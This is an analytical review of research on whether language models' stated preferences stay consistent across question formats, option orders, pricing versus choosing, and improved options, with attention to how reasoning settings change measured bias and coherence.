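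The word pull still doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to agree. Huang therefore replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant agreement, the order of the labels, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. Balancing all of these isolates a tendency to accept whatever proposition the question contains. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had a yes-no contrast of only −0.08, which could be chance, but its pull towards agreement was 0.42 (95% interval from 0.27 to 0.58). An evaluator who balanced only the wording and the order would have judged it one of the least biased models.

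Extended reasoning often reduced the visible bias, moving the yes-no contrast towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. But its components didn't all shrink together. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the word pull. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the pull towards agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as effort rose, while the ordinary yes-no contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. In GPT-5.4-mini, the contrast rose from 0.01 to 0.19 before falling to 0.11. Huang concludes that reasoning changes these biases but does not remove them.

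At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its answers and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%, so there was often no reasoning to test.

More deterministic answers may account for some of the improvement here too. Huang fitted each model's answers with

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, estimated from separate ratings, m is its susceptibility to the wording or order, and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. Suppose m is 0.1 and the model leans moderately towards one course, with θ = 0.3. If s is 0.5, then p₊ is 0.69 and p₋ is 0.60, a bias of 0.09. If s falls to 0.05, both rates are close to 1 and the bias drops to 0.02, although the model is exactly as susceptible as before. On a closer dilemma, with θ = 0.05, the same fall in s would increase the bias from 0.10 to 0.68.

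A model that becomes more one-sided therefore looks less biased on most questions and more biased on the few that are nearly tied. In an open model that Huang examined as a check, s roughly halved when the model reasoned. For Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was 0.03 and every measured bias was small, but Huang considers the model's susceptibility unresolved because so few of the dilemmas were close enough to reveal it. Testing whether reasoning removes a bias requires more questions on which the model is nearly indifferent.

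### Agreement between samples

Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model gives the same answer to one prompt. A single sample can't show whether the model gives that answer almost every time or only half the time. If a model answers B in all 20 samples, its true rate of answering B to that prompt is probably above 86%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval.

But repeated samples of a prompt use the same words in the same order, so a cue that affects one sample can affect all of them. Opus 4.8's twenty answers were all B in both orders, so the researchers couldn't tell from them whether it preferred fairness. Both accounts of consistency predict that samples of one prompt will agree, so this agreement isn't evidence for one account over the other.

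Taking more samples doesn't solve this, because it adds no new questions. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but calculated the margins of error by resampling the 18 dilemmas, since a different set of dilemmas might have given different results. A million more answers to the same questions would barely have narrowed those margins.

Agreement between samples means a little more when the model reasons differently each time, because the answer then doesn't depend on one early word that happened to come up. But researchers have to check that the model did reason. On half of the dilemmas in the Korean study, each of Opus 4.8's forty samples at maximum effort was only a single letter. Even when the reasoning varies, every sample starts from the same prompt, so the samples are less independent than forty people's answers would be.

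Repeated samples are most informative when researchers compare how often two samples agree within the same order with how often they agree across orders. In the earlier example, the model picks the express train in 90% of samples when the express comes first and 40% when it comes second. Two samples from the first order agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the second with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, an average of 0.67. Two samples from different orders agree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is 0.25 lower. For any pair of choice rates, this difference equals the square of the gap between them, here (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25.

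| Behaviour | Agreement within an order | Agreement between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the express | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always answers "A" | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Splits evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leans towards the first option | 0.67 | 0.42 |

This comparison separates random variation from the effect of order, which the judging study's rate of unchanged verdicts doesn't do. If DeepSeek-R1 changes its verdict as often when it gets the same prompt twice as when the options are reordered, its lower score comes from random variation rather than order.

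If a model usually picks the same option, both when a question is repeated in the same order and when its options are reordered, its choice depends on the option rather than its place in the list. The choice could still depend on the option's wording, because a loaded word such as "endangered" moves with its option.

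## Choosing, pricing, rating and answering in free text

A preference reversal occurs when someone ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. For example, a traveller might choose the stopping train over the express but be willing to pay more for a ticket on the express. Psychologists have studied these reversals in people for more than fifty years, and language models show them too.

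### Safe bets and long shots

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets with nearly equal expected payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. After an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

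The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting downwards, but not far enough. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected payoff and the safe bets 7 cents below. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. When another group of students named the most they would pay to buy a bet, the overpricing disappeared and reversals became less common, so the results can also depend on which kind of price people are asked for.

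*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where players staked their own money. Players priced the long shot higher in 81% of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet. They priced the safe bet higher in only 10% of the cases in which they had chosen the long shot. The game also included unattractive bets, made by turning the wins of the other bets into losses. If the largest sum has the most influence on the price, players should undervalue the bet with the largest possible loss, even when they would choose it. They did so in 76% of the cases in which they had chosen that bet, so a general habit of asking high prices could not explain both results.

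The pattern extends beyond gambling to delayed payments. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people tended to choose payments with a short delay but gave higher cash values to those with a long delay. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, also found reversals, at similar levels even after allowing for variability in people's answers.

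### The same test on four models

A LessWrong post describes a 2026 repeat of the gambling test with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Its author registered the design in advance, but is still working on the accompanying preprint and asks readers to criticise the method.

The author gave the models 28 pairs of gambles in which one had better odds and the other a bigger prize, and eight pairs in which one gamble was better outright. The author asked three questions about each pair, each in a new conversation: which gamble the model preferred, how much it would sell the first for, and how much it would sell the second for. Every question was sampled ten times with each of three prompt versions, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

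Let p be the share of choices that favour the safe bet, and q the share of price comparisons that favour it, with ties split evenly. If the model chooses and prices independently, the two answers conflict with probability

inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

Suppose a model chooses the safe bet in 80% of samples. It prices the safe bet higher 30% of the time, the long shot higher 60% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time, so q is 0.35. Its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

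Some of that conflict depends on how the answers are paired. The safe bet is favoured in 80 of 100 choices but in only 35 of 100 price comparisons, so at least 45 pairs conflict however the choices and prices are matched. The minimum conflict rate is therefore the gap between p and q, here 0.45.

With the main version of the prompt, which gave probabilities as decimals, the averages across the four models were as follows.

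| Measure | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% | 17.7 |
| Chooses the safe bet, prices the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% | 13.5 |
| Chooses the long shot, prices the safe bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Unavoidable minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% | 7.1 |
| Inconsistency above the minimum | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.6 |

All four models became more consistent at the highest setting, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were in the same direction as those usually seen in people. Inconsistency was low on the eight pairs where one gamble was outright better, so the models could compare gambles well enough when they didn't have to trade off the odds against the prize.

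The lowest setting may still involve some reasoning, and the author warns that a company's reasoning setting may change several things at once. The highest settings also produced nearly ten times as much visible text on average, so the experiment supports a claim about reasoning settings rather than about reasoning itself.

### Noise or disagreement

About 60% of the improvement, 10.6 points out of 17.7, came from the part of the inconsistency above the minimum. That part equals

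2 × (the smaller of p and q) × (1 − the larger of p and q),

which in the example is 2 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.14. It disappears when the model always chooses the safe bet, or never prices it higher, so it mostly measures how much the answers vary between samples. At the highest settings it had almost gone. The models had become much more decisive, and a large part of their gain in consistency came from that.

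The other 7.1 points may reflect closer agreement between choosing and pricing, because greater decisiveness alone can raise the minimum. If the model in the example became fully decisive without changing either leaning, it would always choose the safe bet and always price the long shot higher, and the minimum would rise from 0.45 to 1. However, noise can also create a gap between p and q when the model leans towards the same bet in both formats, and greater decisiveness can then lower the minimum. A model that chooses the safe bet 95% of the time and prices it higher 60% of the time leans towards the safe bet in both formats, but its minimum is still 0.35. If it then priced the safe bet higher 90% of the time, the minimum would fall to 0.05 without any change in its ranking.

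*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this problem. The test assumes that people have stable preferences but make errors, possibly more in one format than in another. Stable preferences then require only that p and q fall on the same side of one half, not that they be equal. The model with 0.95 and 0.60 passes, and the model with 0.80 and 0.35 fails.

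For a group of people the test is much weaker, because the averages mix individuals who differ. In the 1971 experiment, students chose the safe bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time. A gap like this could arise even if nobody's preference changed. For example, 24 of every 100 students might prefer the safe bet and always choose it, but price it higher only about half the time. The other 76 might prefer the long shot and always price it higher, but choose it only about half the time. The group would then choose the safe bet 62% of the time and price it higher 12% of the time, a wider gap than the real one. This explanation is hard to believe for those students, since 65% of them never described a preference as slight, but we can't rule it out from the group averages alone.

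O'Donoghue and colleagues applied limits of this kind to 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20%. They then linked each person's choices to that person's valuations in 424 experiments that had collected both. With this stronger method, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Surprisingly, choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half the groupings and less cautious in the rest. O'Donoghue and colleagues caution that any rejection might reflect a wrong assumption about the noise.

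Models are easier to test in this respect because a researcher can ask the same model one question many times, with no memory of earlier answers, and so estimate p and q for each pair of gambles. It would be useful to know how many pairs have p and q on opposite sides of one half, and whether reasoning reduces that number. An average minimum of 27.1% doesn't give that number. Ten samples per question would also be too few to tell, for many pairs, which side of one half p and q fall on.

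Ties can also inflate measured inconsistency. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected payoffs. A model that priced every gamble at its expected payoff would give both gambles in such a pair about the same price, and because prices within 25 cents count as a tie, q would be 0.5. If the model then always took the safer gamble, its measured inconsistency would be 50%, all in the direction usually seen in people. Yet its answers would not conflict, because it would be using safety to break a tie. Models do seem to break ties this way. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that most of their models usually took a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected payoff.

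If longer reasoning leads models to calculate expected payoffs, it would remove conflicts from the unequal pairs but leave these ties. The averages at the highest settings could include many such ties or very few. The number matters for the two accounts of consistency because outright reversals suggest that each format prompts a different calculation, whereas ties are compatible with a single ranking.

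The models may also have learned the reversal from the published literature, which the author acknowledges and can't rule out. It would help to test them on gambles in an unfamiliar form, and on the casino's unattractive bets, where the reversal should run in the opposite direction.

### When a model can decline to choose

Models had to answer all these gambling questions. *Mind the Gap* tested what happens when models may also reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". It asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, without a specific scenario. It also gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflict, ranked the values from each set of answers, and correlated the two rankings.

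When given the extra options, the models declined to pick a side in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. Qwen3-8B mostly answered "Depends". The researchers dropped all replies that didn't pick a side and ranked the values using the remaining comparisons. The new rankings agreed much better with forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below.

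Requiring a model to choose a letter can therefore make two formats appear to disagree when the model has no clear preference. But the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 came after the researchers removed the comparisons on which the model was least committed, so it doesn't mean that the model became more consistent. Sixteen values make only 120 pairs, so if a model declines to choose in half of them, about 60 remain for ranking the values.

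The study does not compare models with reasoning on and off. More capable models tended to show better agreement when they could decline to answer the abstract comparisons but had to answer the dilemmas, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models (p = 0.02). The ordinary correlation was weaker (0.42) and not significant. Capability and reasoning often go together in recent models, so this result is at most a hint about the effect of reasoning.

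It would be useful to give one hybrid model the option to answer "Depends", with reasoning on and off. Reasoning tends to make forced choices more one-sided. If the model answered "Depends" as often with reasoning as without it, its one-sided forced choices would be a poor guide to how strong its preferences are.

### Short answers and free text

People rarely ask a chatbot to answer with a single letter. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short decisions with long answers in five families of small open models, each with and without instruction tuning. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who helps himself to the food in your kitchen. Each action came with a list of the values behind it, from a set of 301. Nair and Wang estimated the weight a model gave each value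 from the actions it chose, using a method designed to rate players in team games.

For the long answers, models were asked to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values they most preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. Preferences in the short answers correlated only weakly with those in the long answers, though instruction tuning and related training improved the agreement modestly. The long answers also differed among themselves, and the 10- and 20-argument answers agreed more with each other than with the 5-argument answers.

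Part of the weak correlation could come from noise. If repeated answers in one format correlate with each other at r₁, and in the other format at r₂, then the highest correlation one should expect between the formats is roughly

√(r₁ × r₂).

If two formats have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation between them can't exceed about 0.67, even if the underlying preferences are identical. Nair and Wang sampled the long answers ten times and found that the Olmo model's answers varied considerably, which they think may explain its poor agreement between formats.

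The two scores also measure different things. A model's choice of action depends on all the values at stake together. The order of its arguments may instead reflect what makes an essay persuasive, since a writer can open with the most familiar consideration but decide based on another. It would be fairer to ask the model for a free-text recommendation and record which action it favours.

*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* (Gambee, 2026) came closer to this by presenting the same choices in two formats. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared 12 tasks, two at a time. The tasks included writing a poem about philosophy, designing a water filter and creating a lethal virus, as well as "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one format, the model replied in up to 1,000 tokens of free text, and another model identified which task the reply had picked. In the other, the software forced the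 model to return one of the two options in a fixed structure. Gambee converted the choices into a rating for each task, with "Do nothing" set at zero. A wider gap between two ratings meant a more one-sided choice.

Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats, so the models preferred the same tasks to doing nothing, but the sizes of the ratings often differed by more than the margins of error. Agreement on sign is a fairly easy test, because half of the ten substantive tasks were plainly harmful. The differences in size are also hard to interpret, because if the forced format merely made the models more decisive, all the ratings would stretch by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same.

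Refusals also make the two formats harder to compare. In free text, both models often declined to choose between two tasks they disliked, which left few choices from which to rate the worst tasks. In the structured format they couldn't decline. As in *Mind the Gap*, some of the apparent effect of format may come from forcing the model to answer when it otherwise wouldn't.

Gambee speculates that free text gives a model more opportunity to reason before it decides. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model and Haiku 4.5 is a hybrid, but the experiment did not vary their reasoning, and Gambee lists extended thinking as a topic for later work. Nair and Wang's models were not reasoning models. No experiment appears to have compared a reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart on preferences in free text. Such an experiment would need to test both free-text and single-letter answers, each with reasoning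 on and off.

### Ratings and the choices they imply

Models' ratings can be more consistent than their forced verdicts. Huang also asked for ratings on the moral dilemmas, on a scale from −1 to 1. Frontier models' ratings differed by only 0.12 to 0.21 across logically equivalent forms of the question. Extended reasoning may have brought the forced verdicts closer to the ratings by reducing yes-no biases.

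Ratings of money are less consistent. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how happy or unhappy they would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12. They treat the answers as a measure of how a model values outcomes, and do not claim that models feel anything. The models also chose between sure amounts and gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

When each sum came in its own prompt, the ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then flattened. Marks and Vollberg describe them with the curve

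rating = β × amountᵖ,

where the power, p, shows how quickly extra money loses its effect. At p = 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. Across the nine instruction-tuned models p ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Most of the models also rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size, although people in a similar experiment had rated them about equally.

The models' choices did not follow these ratings. With p at 0.2, a win of £10 gets only about 1.6 times the rating of a win of £1. An even chance of £10 or nothing has an average rating of 0.79β, while a sure £4 gets 1.32β, so a model following its ratings would choose the sure £4, even though the gamble's expected payoff is £5. When a gamble had the higher expected payoff, GPT-5-nano, Kimi K2.5 and three other models took it at least 94% of the time. The preference for gains also largely disappeared from the models' choices. Marks and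 Vollberg found that a formula based on a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than one based on money.

This is a looser kind of inconsistency than choosing one bet and pricing another higher, because the models rated single outcomes, and inferring a preference between gambles from those ratings requires an assumption about how to combine them. The models still generally rated more money higher, so the formats could produce the same ranking of outcomes but different distances between them.

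The nine models include GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model that took the gamble about half the time even when the gamble had the lower expected payoff. GPT-5-nano, a reasoning model, followed expected payoffs closely. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models belong to different generations and the experiment varied how the questions were presented, not the reasoning.

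That presentation had a large effect. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the sums together in one prompt, p rose from below about 0.2 to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the ratings became nearly proportional to the money, much as the choices already were. Similarly, the models in the LessWrong experiment chose between two gambles side by side but priced each one alone, so some of the reversals may come from seeing one option at a time rather than from naming a price. Asking for both prices in a single prompt, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, would help separate these two possible causes.

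## Whether preferences follow when an option gets better or worse

One kind of consistency test makes an option better or worse and checks that the model doesn't switch away from the improved option or towards the worsened one. For example, a traveller who prefers the stopping train to the express should still prefer it if the stopping train becomes ten minutes faster. Tests that reword or reorder the question leave the options unchanged and check that the answer stays the same.

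In general, someone who prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, should also prefer A+ to B. If they choose B over A+, their preferences are circular. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Caspar Hare for this idea and use it to test Mazeika and colleagues' claim that large models have coherent values.

The principle has an exception when someone can't compare two options. Someone who can't compare a small faith's freedom to worship with the survival of a frog may still be unable to compare them if the faith gains a slightly larger site. If forced to choose both times, they might pick the faith the first time and the frog the second, though neither choice expresses a preference. Philosophers have used such cases to argue that some options are incomparable. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, replies that the argument works only for people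 with an independent reason to trust transitivity (preferences don't run in circles) more than completeness (any two options can be ranked or are equally good). A circle in a model's choices therefore shows that they don't fit one complete ranking, but not whether the model has contradictory preferences or lacks some preferences.

### Seven degrees of happiness

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven statements. One of the original outcomes is that a human is happy for ten minutes. In their slides, the worst version of it is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

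The researchers left out outcomes that could vary only in amount, such as gifts of money, and asked for versions of each outcome that differ in quality or severity. A model should seldom be able to find the better version by comparing two numbers, the way it can with gambles.

The researchers started with 146 ladders and used another model, GPT-5.5, to check them. GPT-5.5 had to prefer the higher rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven shuffled rungs in the right order. It also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. On that last check, nine ladders passed clearly, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive, but an inconclusive result did not rule a ladder out. One hundred ladders remained. Some of their steps may still change more than one property, in which case a model could reasonably prefer a lower rung.

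In the main experiment, each model compared every rung with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, such as one that saves an alligator from death. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. Each ladder and comparison statement thus give a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, one for each rung. The curve is strictly monotone if the rate never falls from one rung to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

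Ajayi and colleagues illustrate the rule with two curves.

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

GLM-4.5, an open hybrid model, showed a real failure. It chose human happiness over the alligator's life less often at the fourth rung than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

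Each model produced 3,000 curves, and a model's score is the percentage that pass. The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. But when the models compared two rungs of one ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the failures contradict the models' own rankings and don't just reflect disagreement about which rung is better. This is persuasive for most failures, though each of the few direct comparisons that went wrong could account for several failed curves.

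The models did respond to the rungs. In 95.1% of cases, a regression fitted to 80% of a ladder's comparisons predicted the remaining 20% better with the true rungs than with shuffled ones. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that doesn't reason, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning on.

### Six models with reasoning off and on

Six models ran in both modes. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend on the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. This test checks whether the ladder's statement tends to win more often as it improves, so a curve can pass despite local dips.

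| Model | Monotone, off | Monotone, on | Significant trend, off | Significant trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

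Monotonicity rose in five models and fell in GLM-4.5. The gains were large in the GPT-5.4 family and small in the others. Opus 4.6's gain is about 120 of its 3,000 curves. Thirty curves share each ladder's wording, and Ajayi and colleagues give no margins of error for the differences, so a gain of that size might not appear with a new set of ladders.

The cost of each run is a rough measure of how much the model reasoned. GPT-5.4 Nano's run cost about $5 with reasoning off and $18 with it on. GLM-4.5's cost rose from about $10 to $345, the largest proportional increase among the six models, yet GLM-4.5 was the only one that became less monotone.

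Turning reasoning on also changed the prompt. With reasoning off, the prompt allowed only a letter as the answer. With reasoning on, it instructed the model to take its time, reason through the question and answer in a set format. The new prompt alone can't be enough to raise the score, because GLM-4.5 received it too and its score didn't rise.

The GPT-5.4 models, which had the largest gains, also had a much lower output limit. With reasoning on, the researchers capped their output at 150 or 200 tokens but allowed the other four reasoning configurations 3,000. If the cap included hidden reasoning, the GPT-5.4 models would have run out of tokens on the questions they reasoned about longest. The analysis omits answers without a readable letter, so the hardest comparisons may be missing from some curves.

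A different set of tests gave results consistent with those for GPT-5.4. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity and completeness. Across several families and sizes, models with thinking enabled satisfied these axioms more often than models without it.

### Curves that pass without rising

A flat curve passes strict monotonicity, because the rule forbids falls but doesn't require a rise. Ajayi and colleagues don't discuss this weakness. The examples below are hypothetical.

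| Behaviour | Win rates from rung 1 to rung 7 | Strictly monotone | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches once, to the improved option | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Always picks the ladder's statement | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| Always picks the comparison statement | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| Always answers "A" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Rises, with one answer out of place | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | No | Yes |

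A model in complete position lock would score 100%, because all its win rates would be 0.5. A model that tossed a fair coin for each answer would pass on only about 0.2% of curves, because chance would nearly always produce a dip somewhere. Neither model responds to the rungs, so their scores differ only because one gives more repeatable answers than the other.

With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves pass, but only 58.0% have a significant trend. So at least 22.1% of its curves pass without a significant trend, which is more than a quarter of those that pass. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. Opus has the highest score in the study partly because many of its choices hardly change when the options improve.

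Reasoning reduced the share of significant trends in all six models, including the five whose monotonicity rose. Greater decisiveness could produce both changes. Suppose that without reasoning a model's win rates are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, because it answers "A" in both orders on three rungs. The curve has a clear upward trend but fails the monotonicity test because it drops at the fourth rung. If reasoning removes the bias towards "A" and the model then picks the ladder's statement every time, all seven win rates become 1. The curve now passes the test but has no trend. The model has become less sensitive to order, which is an improvement, but the new curve gives no evidence that its choice depends on how good the option is.

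Flat curves can't account for the whole gain in GPT-5.4 Nano. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% of its curves both pass and have a significant trend, because only 25.3% pass. With reasoning on, 58.2% pass and 76.8% have a trend, so at least

58.2 + 76.8 − 100 = 35.0%

do both. Nano therefore gained curves that rise in the right order. The same arithmetic leaves the question open for the other five models. In GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, the share that do both lies between 36.4% and 54.1% with reasoning off and between 44.3% and 70.0% with it on. Counting the curves that do both would settle the matter.

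The trend test treats the ten answers in each order as independent, but the researchers set the temperature to 0, so those answers will often be near-copies of one another. As a result, the test will overstate the significance of some trends.

Alexander and Kling (2026) treat flat curves as a warning in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. They adapted a survey about cleaner rivers and lakes, asking six models to advise a household whether to vote for a policy that would raise its taxes. The share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers for a household income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. Haiku would pass a test that only required support not to rise with the tax, but Alexander and Kling count its flat curve as failing the most basic test. In an earlier round, when asked for the most that a household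 on $100,000 should pay, Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, so a very high value for clean water is unlikely to explain its yes votes at $3,000. Alexander and Kling didn't swap the order of "Yes" and "No", and they suggest that a bias towards one of them could have flattened the curve.

Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, put a lower price on an improvement across a whole region than on the same improvement in the local area, which the region contains, in five of eight scored comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did not make this error. All the models in the voting task could reason before answering, so these results don't show what effect turning reasoning on has.

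In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) counted a model as responding only if its choices changed by a minimum amount. Models played a game in which the choice worth the most points also brought a penalty, such as less computing power or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. A gradual response had to move the choice rate in one direction by at least 15 percentage points overall, and a sudden switch had to move it by at least 20. Across eight models and six scenarios, one of which offered free time as a reward, five of the 48 combinations showed a clear trade-off under the full criteria, and 26 showed none. Claude Opus 4.1's choices didn't vary at all in four of the six scenarios, all of which would pass a test that only checked that the choice rate never moved in the wrong direction.

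A flat curve isn't always a fault. Mikaelson and colleagues told the models to maximise their points, so a model that ignored the penalties may have been following instructions. In the ladder experiment, a model might prefer every degree of human happiness to a very bad alternative, in which case the curve can't show whether the model prefers more happiness to less. Researchers could leave such curves unscored, or choose alternatives that the model prefers to the bottom rung but not to the top one.

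Those alternatives are easy to find when the options are sums of money. When Tak and colleagues offered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a sure sum or a gamble, its choice switched sharply at about the point where the gamble's expected payoff overtook the sure sum. When the prompt told the model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled across the tested range. Plotted against the payoff, its choices then form a nearly flat curve, which would do well on strict monotonicity even though the model had stopped responding to the payoff.

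### Religion, freedom and animals

Average monotonicity in the ladder experiment varied widely by subject. With reasoning off, it was 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning on, the figures were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that writing about religion and freedom contains real moral disagreement, which the models reproduce, while writing about saving lives contains much less.

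The evidence for this is thin because some subjects have few ladders. Religion has one, personal freedom three, and life and species four, while American politics has 29. One badly written rung could explain the whole result for religion. The two averages also cover different models, nine with reasoning off and seven with it on, and only six are in both groups. Part of the rise from 68% to 89% may come from leaving out weak models, such as a version of GLM-4.5 that had only the first stage of training and scored 10.1% overall.

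Comparisons within a single model avoid the second problem. In GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the score on life and species from 56% to 90% and on religion from 7% to 10%. In GPT-5.4 Mini, it added 28 points on global politics and 7 on personal freedom. These figures support the view that reasoning helps more on some subjects than on others, though the religion result still depends on a single ladder. A model that always puts saving a life first would pass every time with a flat curve. Ajayi and colleagues break down monotonicity by subject, but not the trends, so flat curves might account for much of the gain on life and species.

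### Whether reasoning reveals values or creates coherence

Ajayi and colleagues argue that if reasoning created coherence, it should help most on the subjects where preferences are least coherent. It helped least on those subjects, so they infer that reasoning gives a model access to evaluative structure it already has but can't supply structure that is absent. On this view, GPT-5.4 already has fairly orderly values about living things, which reasoning helps it apply, but it has no such values about religion.

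By the researchers' own criterion, the comparison between models suggests instead that reasoning creates coherence. Among the GPT-5.4 models, Nano had the lowest score without reasoning and gained the most from it, 32.9 points, compared with 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model. The researchers interpret this as reasoning compensating for limited capacity. That is possible, but the same explanation could also have accounted for large gains on the least coherent subjects. Their slides also describe the effect differently, saying that more reasoning seems to "induce" greater coherence.

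Direct comparisons between rungs give mixed evidence on whether reasoning only gives a model access to an order it already had. Without reasoning, Nano already picked the higher rung 95.8% of the time, which favours the access explanation, since Nano had most of the order and may have failed to use it against outside alternatives. But Nano got every direct comparison right on only 24 of the 100 ladders without reasoning and on 64 with it, so reasoning also made its ordering more accurate. In GLM-4.5 and Nemotron 3 Super, the number of perfect ladders fell with reasoning, from 63 to 49 and from 47 to 20 respectively, which shouldn't happen if reasoning only gave access to an existing order.

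Ranking versions of an option from worst to best also requires much less than having a value for each. A model can infer from the wording alone that the happiest moment of someone's life is happier than a flicker of contentment. To choose consistently between that moment and an alligator's life, it must also place both on a common scale. The recomputation account can explain the same results without such a scale, if reasoning helps a model extract degrees of benefit or harm from the text but helps little when the text raises considerations that people weigh differently. Unequal gains across subjects therefore don't favour latent values over recomputation.

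Other experiments suggest that reasoning can change which values a model expresses as well as how clearly it expresses them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that written reasoning made models' value profiles more predictable and also shifted them towards self-enhancement, such as power and achievement, and conservation, such as security and tradition. Alexander and Kling report that letting a model reason before it named a maximum tax multiplied Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. If models have latent values, reasoning may have corrected quick answers that distorted them, but testing this would require an independent way to tell which answers are distorted.

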